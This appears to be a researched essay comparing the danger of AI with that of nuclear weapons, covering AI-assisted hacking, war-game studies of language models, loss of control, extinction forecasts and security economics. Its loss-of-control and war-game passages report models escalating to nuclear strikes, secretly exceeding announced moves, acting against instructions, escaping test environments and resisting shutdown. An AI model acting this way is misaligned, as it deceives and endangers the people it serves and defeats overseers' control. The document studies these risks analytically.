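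Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a month after Mythos launched that early fears about hacking looked exaggerated. One quiet month is weak evidence, because only selected organisations could use the model. By June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were warning that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep malicious users from getting these abilities.

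None of this work measures deaths. Past attacks suggest that services are usually restored before many people die. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine, and the utilities' staff restored it within hours, partly by hand. To kill people on the scale of a nuclear war, an attack would have to disable power or water in many countries for months and keep thwarting repairs, or destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace. Defenders have the same models and are using them to fix flaws. A cyberattack alone looks like the least plausible way to reach hundreds of millions of deaths. It could still make another disaster worse, for example by shutting hospitals during a pandemic or putting false warnings on a military screen.

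### AI that makes nuclear war more likely

AI could also kill people by making it more likely that somebody fires any of the 12,000 or so existing nuclear warheads. A machine launching the missiles itself is the least likely version of this danger, though it is the popular one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders are too attached to their own judgement to give away the biggest decision they could ever make. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch, and American law calls for keeping a human in the loop. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

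The commentary's greater concern is how AI might change what human leaders believe and how long they have to think. Leaders who expect AI to give one side a permanent and decisive lead may come to see a rival's progress as a mortal threat. They are likely to misjudge that progress because they cannot count AI capability as they count missiles. Faked images have also already misled heads of state. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide what to do, but gliding hypersonic weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, could cut that to under ten minutes. AI's role here seems overstated. Russia put its Avangard glider into service in 2019, before the current AI boom, and satellites can detect the launch of a glider's rocket much as they detect any other. For decades, missiles fired from submarines close to the coast have also been able to arrive within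 about ten minutes.

Another danger is that AI could help find second-strike forces, the weapons that could survive a surprise attack and hit back. Deterrence depends on these weapons, which are mainly submarines and missiles on trucks. AI is good at picking faint patterns out of satellite images and sonar recordings. If leaders came to believe that a rival could find most of their launchers, they would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before losing them. Finding the launchers would be hard, because the oceans are very large and the attacker would have to find almost all of them at the same moment, since one American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads on each. But leaders' belief that a rival could do it might be dangerous long before any rival can, since neither side can check how good the other's tracking is.

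Leaders might also get bad advice from AI. Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested how three models would behave as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels of escalation.

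| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. This suggests that testing a model in one kind of crisis is not enough to certify it as safe.

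The figures for all-out war are much weaker evidence than they look. Each model played a side 14 times, so Gemini's 7% is one case and GPT-5.2's 14% is two. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because random accidents, which Payne included to imitate the confusion of war, escalated a less extreme choice by the model. Only one model deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents could only escalate. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, which raised the move by one to three levels. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games.

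News reports mostly repeated a different figure, 95%, but differed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats, and in the paper's main results it is the share of games in which both sides signalled. Other reports give it as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Both could be true, because the table's percentages imply that 32 of the 42 sides used tactical nuclear weapons, enough to cover 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. But the public heard mostly about detonations, which are very different from threats.

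*Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* objects that 21 games are very few and that no humans played the same scenarios, so the study cannot show that the models are more warlike than people. However, Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

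*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) poses a more interesting challenge to Payne's experiment. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons lab, League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let AI players write their own moves and set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began when that side was instead explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the games' objectives cause the escalation, rather than a disposition in the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and they changed both the goals and the menu of moves from Payne's experiment, so they cannot tell which change mattered. Their explanation is not very comforting, since a real government in a crisis would have objectives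 and would tell its AI adviser what they were.

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists. How much that raises the danger depends on whether leaders follow the advice, which none of the war games tested. People still make every final decision on this route, and so far the path from AI advice to a nuclear attack has always stopped at that step.

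### Loss of control

Loss of control could cause mass death without anyone intending it. An AI system would have to pursue an aim that conflicts with human survival, escape its operators' control, gain money and computers, and obtain a physical means of killing, which could be any of the other three routes. It would also have to keep people from noticing in time, or from acting once they noticed.

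Some of the early steps no longer look fanciful. Developers have reported agents that acted against their instructions, and the skills Epoch AI measured in Mythos Preview are the ones a system would need to break into other computers. There is also some evidence of deception. In Payne's games, when Claude chose moves in the upper part of the scale, it went beyond what it had announced at least 60% of the time. But players made an announcement and separately chose a secret action, which encourages bluffing, so the result is better evidence that Claude can deceive than that it is inclined to.

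Researchers have studied the later steps far less. In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that helped to develop Cold War nuclear strategy, looked at the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI could cause it through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and left aside whether an AI would try.

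They thought nuclear weapons would most likely not kill everyone, even if an AI fired every warhead in the world. The fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. They thought disease could plausibly cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

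Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not do this, because people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to organise production of the gases on that scale without international monitors noticing, or without anybody being able to stop it.

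The team found four conditions that an AI would have to meet to cause extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launches or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going without humans, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

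The fourth condition is probably the one that AI can't meet at present. People mine the fuel, repair the power lines and make the chips, so an AI that killed them all would soon lose its electricity. Better robots would weaken that protection. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The first condition on the RAND list may be too strict. Bostrom and others who fear superintelligence argue that a very capable system with almost any large goal would seek resources and resist anyone who might switch it off. Humanity could then die as a side effect, much as animals do when people clear a forest. The RAND team also considered only three known threats, and a system far more intelligent than people might find a fourth. But nobody can test this argument, because it depends on abilities that no existing system has, and its proponents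 can explain away any obstacle by assuming a cleverer machine.

### Comparing these routes with nuclear war

Research teams that disagree about nuclear winter can calculate the amount of soot and compare their results. For AI, researchers have measured early steps towards a catastrophe, such as how well novices plan or how often a model completes a simulated attack, but they have hardly any numbers for the harm that could follow. No estimate of deaths from an AI-assisted pandemic or an AI system that humans have lost control of is nearly as detailed as the famine estimates for nuclear war. Any figure for AI therefore involves more guesswork, though this doesn't mean that the danger is smaller.

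The worst case for loss of control over AI is deadlier than the worst case for nuclear war. After a nuclear war, the soot would clear regardless of what the survivors did. An AI system pursuing the survivors' deaths, or the resources they needed to live, could keep acting against them and adapt to their responses. So people can reasonably fear extinction from AI while thinking it very unlikely from nuclear weapons, though there is less evidence for extinction from AI than for the other outcomes.

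The two dangers are also hard to rank because they overlap. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year without AI and 1.2% with it, and the war would kill a billion people, the expected loss with AI would be 12 million deaths a year. Abolishing nuclear weapons would prevent all 12 million, and removing AI would prevent 2 million of them, so adding the two figures would count those 2 million deaths twice. AI could also lower the risk of war, for example by helping officers recognise a false alarm, and its contribution to expected deaths from nuclear war would then be negative.

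Having fewer nuclear warheads would also reduce the danger from AI, because bad advice from an AI model in a crisis could then kill fewer people. Vermeer, who opposes shutting down AI development, recommends cutting nuclear arsenals as one way to lower the risk of extinction from AI or other causes.

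## What forecasts and past records say about the odds

Researchers have mostly tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by asking people, because famine models and laboratory trials do not provide it. The best-known attempt to cover both AI and nuclear weapons is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023.

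### The tournament

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had beaten most others in earlier forecasting contests, mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or extinction risks in general. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams. They also explained their forecasts in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

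It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be settled until 2100, and impossible to reward a correct forecast of extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also guess what the others will forecast and the best guessers earn more. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

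The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed a tenth of humanity within five years, which is the usual threshold, and included deaths from a nuclear winter. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI forecasts come from Hadshar, and the nuclear ones come from a separate account by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
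|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In the specialists' column, about 30 AI experts answered for AI and 13 nuclear experts answered for nuclear weapons. The AI experts' higher figure, 12% against 8%, might mean that AI is the greater danger, or only that AI experts are more pessimistic than nuclear experts. The superforecasters answered both sets of questions, so their figures are the better comparison.

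They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast is a rough method, but it suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of nuclear ones to end in extinction. That difference fits the fear that a hostile AI system would keep looking for survivors.

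The superforecasters could truthfully call AI either more or less dangerous than nuclear weapons, depending on which outcome they meant. They rated nuclear weapons as more likely to cause the billion deaths Gates referred to, and AI as more likely to cause the extinction that the 2023 statement warned of.

Which risk ranks higher also depends on the date. For the period up to 2030, the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as more likely than AI to cause both catastrophe and extinction, with a 0.001% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI. The specialists put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1% for nuclear weapons and 0.35% for AI, but by 2050 at 3.4% for nuclear weapons and 5% for AI.

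### Why the two groups disagreed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, even with money on offer for persuading others. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The sceptics about AI mostly raised logistical objections. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and that governments would fight back and keep AI away from critical systems. The worried forecasters replied that companies and governments will hand over those systems for efficiency, that a capable system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once. The main dispute about nuclear weapons was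 over nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would. This dispute probably explains why superforecasters and nuclear specialists differed by a factor of two on catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven on extinction.

The results also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that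 recent progress in AI was hype, and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A later, more focused attempt did no better at producing agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the questions that divided them. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Small differences in method are unlikely to explain a roughly 170-fold gap between two informed groups.

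### How the AI forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the participants had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

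These results don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about the danger as well. Both groups *overestimated* progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and they were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. People who did well on those questions were about as worried about the long-term risks as people who did badly.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under that condition, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI specialists. So by the superforecasters' own reasoning, faster progress than they expected should make them about four times as worried, though still much less worried than the specialists. Most of the disagreement is about what very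 capable AI would do, and an AI winning a mathematics medal doesn't settle that question.

### Other estimates

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published the most-quoted individual estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. His ratio is a hundred to one and the superforecasters' is about five to one, so Hadshar's statement that he and they agree on the ratios between risks does not hold for these two. The gap is partly due to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential and would include a world where everyone lives on under the permanent control of machines.

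The most thorough survey of nuclear risk alone is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024). They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The typical participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median forecast stayed the same when participants supposed that missile submarines would become easier to detect, which counts somewhat against the fear that AI will undermine deterrence by finding them.

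The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament. Spread over the period it covers, 1% is about 0.05% a year. In the tournament, superforecasters gave about 0.06% a year to a nuclear catastrophe that would kill some eighty times as many people. The larger catastrophe can't be more likely than the smaller one, because it would count as both. The two groups had different members, and the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many people were more frightened. Even so, the mismatch suggests that these forecasts are too imprecise for a factor-of-two difference to mean much.

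In mid-2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers who work on language software whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 active researchers in the sample, 36% of those who took a side agreed. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could still call it plausible, so the result doesn't show that a third of AI researchers expect such a catastrophe, though it is often cited that way. The sample was also only about 5% of the field and leaned heavily towards Americans and Twitter users. But some respondents who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war, so the figure may understate how many were seriously worried.

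A much larger survey in 2023 did ask for probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that the mean was 16.2%. The event was a discussion at Harvard, where the audience's average was 50.5% before anyone spoke. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, and a weaker form of the same selection could affect any survey on the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them assumed the doomers' perspective.

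In late 2025, MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning in between. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or very serious damage to democracy or privacy, so one costly cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. This broad definition helps explain why the result sounds far more alarming than the tournament's. IDM also says the earlier tournament put extinction from AI near 3%, but that was the AI specialists' figure, and the superforecasters' was an eighth of that.

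The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest survey to define a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Experts were surveyed in May and June 2026 about two possible futures. If AI progresses slowly and remains only a capable assistant, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, it is 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, including AI.

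The survey has no separate figure for nuclear weapons, but its other figures give an upper limit of roughly 5%. That is the combined risk from all causes other than AI in the fast future. In the slow one, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, so a 2% chance from AI implies roughly another 5% from everything else, including pandemics as well as nuclear war. These experts therefore seem to think that the other dangers stay about the same however fast AI progresses. They rank AI well above nuclear war in the fast future, but nuclear war could still be the greater danger in the slow one. The slow future looks less likely, because models already do much more than assist in software and mathematics, though robots are further behind.

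### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

For nuclear weapons there is also a record to go on, the 81 quiet years since August 1945. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, turns such a record into a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial, and that the trials are alike and independent. With *s* = 0 and *n* = 81, the chance of nuclear use in the next year is 1/83, or 1.2%. The same assumptions give an 82/156, or 53%, chance of 74 more years without nuclear use, and therefore a 47% chance of at least one use by the end of 2100.

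Those numbers are higher than most experts' estimates, partly because the starting assumption treats a 90% yearly chance of nuclear war as just as believable as a 1% chance. Hardly anybody in 1945 thought that. The record by itself can rule out very high values. If the yearly chance had been above 3.6%, the probability of 81 years without nuclear war would have been less than 5%. The record is much less useful for distinguishing between low values. The probability of 81 such years is 44% at a yearly chance of 1% and 92% at 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and anyone who had good reasons to believe in 1% can go on believing it.

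The formula also gives 1.2% for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, because there have been no such wars either, although such a war must be less likely than the use of a single bomb. The tournament's forecasters also differed on which past events to count. Some counted no catastrophes, others counted one or two hostile uses, and some excluded Hiroshima and Nagasaki because they happened in a world war. One team wrote that such choices could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

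Close calls also provide some evidence about the odds of nuclear war. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers established that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

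How much these episodes should worry people depends on how close they came to causing war. Petrov could not launch a strike himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Suppose there have been ten alarms this serious since 1945. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving all ten was 90%, and the average risk from false alarms was about 0.12% a year. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of surviving all ten was still 35%, and the risk was 1.2% a year. The absence of war is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. The 1979 and 1983 alarms support both optimists, who stress that officers catch errors, and pessimists, who stress that warning systems make them.

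A forecast for a single tense year fell between those two figures. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35%. Its forecasters thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely route to escalation.

AI has no track record comparable to that of nuclear weapons. If the record starts with ChatGPT in November 2022, there have been four years without an AI catastrophe. The rule of succession then gives a one-in-six chance of one in the next year, but that estimate isn't credible. The record by itself rules out only yearly chances above about 53%, which is too high a limit to be reassuring. AI's capabilities have also changed much more over its record than those of nuclear weapons have. A warhead from 1985 could do roughly what a warhead can do now, so the years without a nuclear catastrophe in the 1980s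 are still some evidence about the risk today. The harmlessness of a 2022 chatbot is very weak evidence about a model that can break into computer networks. AI agents' escapes from test environments might one day provide a record of close calls, but nobody can yet say how likely any of them was to end in deaths.

### From probabilities to expected deaths

The superforecasters' medians can be turned into expected deaths if one is willing to guess how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. Take one billion for both risks, a little above the threshold, and a world population of 8.2 billion. Then

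expected deaths = (chance of catastrophe − chance of extinction) × 1 billion + chance of extinction × 8.2 billion

Expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 are 3.926% of a billion plus 0.074% of 8.2 billion, or about 45 million. For AI, they are 1.75% of a billion plus 0.38% of 8.2 billion, or about 49 million. The totals are close, but about 87% of the expected deaths from nuclear weapons come from wars that most of humanity survives, while about 64% of those from AI come from extinction.

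The second and third rows of the next table each change a single input. The last row replaces all four probabilities.

| Assumptions | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians, one billion deaths per catastrophe | 45 million | 49 million |
| Same, but a nuclear catastrophe kills two billion | 85 million | 49 million |
| Same as the first row, but the chance of AI extinction is 0.088% | 45 million | 28 million |
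| Specialists' medians, one billion deaths per catastrophe | 120 million | 336 million |

Estimates of deaths in a war between the United States and Russia differ so widely that a change of two billion is modest. If the soot rises, nuclear weapons are clearly worse. They also come out as more dangerous with the 0.088% in the third row. That figure is the median among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, so it is no less reasonable than the one it replaces.

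Counting future generations puts AI far ahead again. If we include the 100 billion people who would have lived had extinction not occurred, and leave the assumptions about soot and software unchanged, the second row becomes 159 million for nuclear weapons and 429 million for AI.

The choice to use medians also affects the result. Expected loss is an average over everything that might happen, and a median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was three times the median, so using the mean would have made AI look much worse. The calculation also leaves out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. For instance, a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people would add 5 million expected deaths, more than the gap in the first row.

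### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some people think these probabilities are worse than useless. Forecasters have a proven record only over months, perhaps a year or two, but these questions run to 2100. In most cases nobody will ever be able to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, because the world's survival would fit a 0.4% chance of extinction about as well as a 3% chance. Forecasters who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so the numbers may reflect temperament as much as knowledge of any one subject.

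The way a question is worded can change the answers enormously. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to an experiment in the full report. When the researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that its staff had been surprised too, and that experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed. That is plausible, but as the reader pointed out, even an effect a thousand times smaller would lower estimates by a factor of a thousand, turning a 3% chance into 1 in 33,000.

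Williams and colleagues concede that long-range accuracy is largely untested and that a number can make a forecast sound more certain than it is. But they argue that people who leave out the numbers are still guessing at the odds. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs rated the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy that it was "a fair chance", and he reportedly took that to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. A government that funds missile defence but not AI safety, or the reverse, is already acting as if it knew something about the odds. Stating a number at least lets other people dispute its estimate.

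The reply is convincing for some uses of these estimates but not for others. Stating probabilities, rather than using vaguer words, helped to show that the tournament's disagreement about AI was mostly about what capable systems would do, and that the expected deaths from nuclear war depend heavily on soot. But the estimates aren't accurate enough to rank the two risks, because doubling one death toll is enough to reverse the order. Deciding whether a risk deserves serious attention takes much less accuracy. The superforecasters were the less worried group in 2022, and they underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the smallest death toll that would count as one, still comes to about 17 million expected deaths.

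## Does greater danger call for greater security?

People who consider AI at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons often conclude that companies and governments should protect it at least as strictly as they protect warheads. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI's expected loss is at least as large as that of nuclear weapons.
2. Security measures would cut it.
3. The cut is worth what the measures cost, including any benefits of AI that people would have to give up.
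4. So AI needs security at least as strict as nuclear weapons have.

The forecasts are too rough to establish the claim about expected loss. Even if the claim is true, it justifies greater security only if that security would work and its drawbacks would be acceptable. A supereruption at Yellowstone could cause a worldwide famine, but posting soldiers around the park wouldn't prevent the eruption. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. A worldwide speed limit of 10 km/h would prevent most of those deaths, but hardly anyone would accept driving that slowly.

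The phrase "at least as strict" is also unclear. It could mean using the same methods, such as vaults and armed guards, but a guard can't stop someone in another country from copying a file. It could mean spending as much money, or leaving no more risk than nuclear security does. Under that last meaning, a more dangerous technology would need a lower chance of failure. RAND's scale for AI security, SL1 to SL5, avoids this ambiguity because it ranks protection by the attackers it could stop.

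People who want to apply nuclear security methods to AI usually have reasons beyond the size of the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists much as states have kept fissile material from them. States would control who gets AI chips, protect research secrets and model weights, and require safeguards in the models. The paper argues that this is feasible because few companies can make the chips and most of the computing power is in large data centres. Whether it is feasible doesn't depend on which technology is more dangerous.

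### How much security is worth buying

The standard way to work out how much to spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has information that a thief could steal. Let *v* be the chance of a breach with the protection it already has, *L* the loss if a breach happens, and *z* the extra money it spends on security. In the simplest version, the spending lowers the chance of a breach to

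v / (az + 1)

where *a* measures how effective the money is. If *a* is one per billion dollars, the first $1 billion halves the chance of a breach. Halving it again takes another $2 billion, and halving it once more takes another $4 billion. The company wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

vL / (az + 1) + z

It should keep spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

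z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If *avL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the best extra spending is zero.

Suppose a breach has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 billion. If *a* is one per billion dollars, *avL* is 100, its square root is 10, and the best spending is $9 billion. The next table shows how the best spending changes with the size of the loss and the effectiveness of security.

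| Case | Loss from a breach | *a* (per billion dollars) | Best spending | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 trillion | 1 | $9 billion | 1% |
| Loss 100 times larger | $100 trillion | 1 | $99 billion | 0.1% |
| Security 100 times less effective | $1 trillion | 0.01 | Zero | 10% |
| Both changes | $100 trillion | 0.01 | $900 billion | 1% |

Greater danger does call for more spending when nothing else changes, but a loss 100 times larger justifies spending only 11 times as much. It also doesn't justify reducing the remaining risk to the level of the smaller danger. After the company spends $99 billion, its expected loss is still $100 billion, compared with $10 billion in the starting case. Getting down to $10 billion would require spending another $900 billion to reduce the expected loss by only $90 billion.

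The danger in the third row is as great as in the first, but the company should spend nothing extra, because halving the chance of a breach would cost $100 billion and be worth only $50 billion. So two technologies can be equally dangerous and call for different security budgets.

The last row shows that AI can be worth protecting even if it is hard to protect. With $100 trillion at stake, roughly a year of world output, halving the chance of a breach is worth $5 trillion, far more than the $100 billion it would cost. How much to spend on security that works badly therefore depends on how much there is to lose.

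For the kinds of formula that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this ceiling to AI agents. It advises organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on human review, automatic cut-offs and records of what their agents do. It also points out that an organisation without such records can't estimate the harm, so it can't tell whether it is spending too much.

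The 37% ceiling depends on each extra dollar doing less good than the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, notes that later work found cases where the ceiling fails. Suppose a thief has five ways into a company's network, and closing each one costs $10 billion. If the thief can easily find any that are left open, spending $40 billion achieves nothing, but spending $50 billion stops the theft. With an expected loss of $100 billion, it is worth spending the $50 billion, which is half the loss. Protecting model weights may be partly like this, because a spy needs only one way in.

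Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend money. In another of their formulas, the chance of a breach is *v* raised to the power *az* + 1. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) explains that under this formula, protection becomes extremely expensive as *v* gets close to 1. If *v* is exactly 1, no amount of money helps, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. If a model's weights are already public, protecting them would be pointless for the same reason, however dangerous the model is, though it might have been well worth doing before the release.

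### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb's calculation is about a company that could lose money and carry on. The harms people fear from AI would fall mostly on people outside the company, might be permanent, and could come from attackers who change their plans when the defences change.

A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and theft of its AI model could cause $100 trillion of damage. By the calculation above, its owners would do best to spend $9 billion on security, while everyone else would want them to spend $99 billion. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the economic model that adds outsiders' losses to the company's own, and concludes that private firms need extra incentives to spend enough. This is a good reason for governments to set a minimum, whether or not AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This problem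 hardly arises for warheads, because the state that guards them is also responsible for protecting the people they could kill, at least those within its borders.

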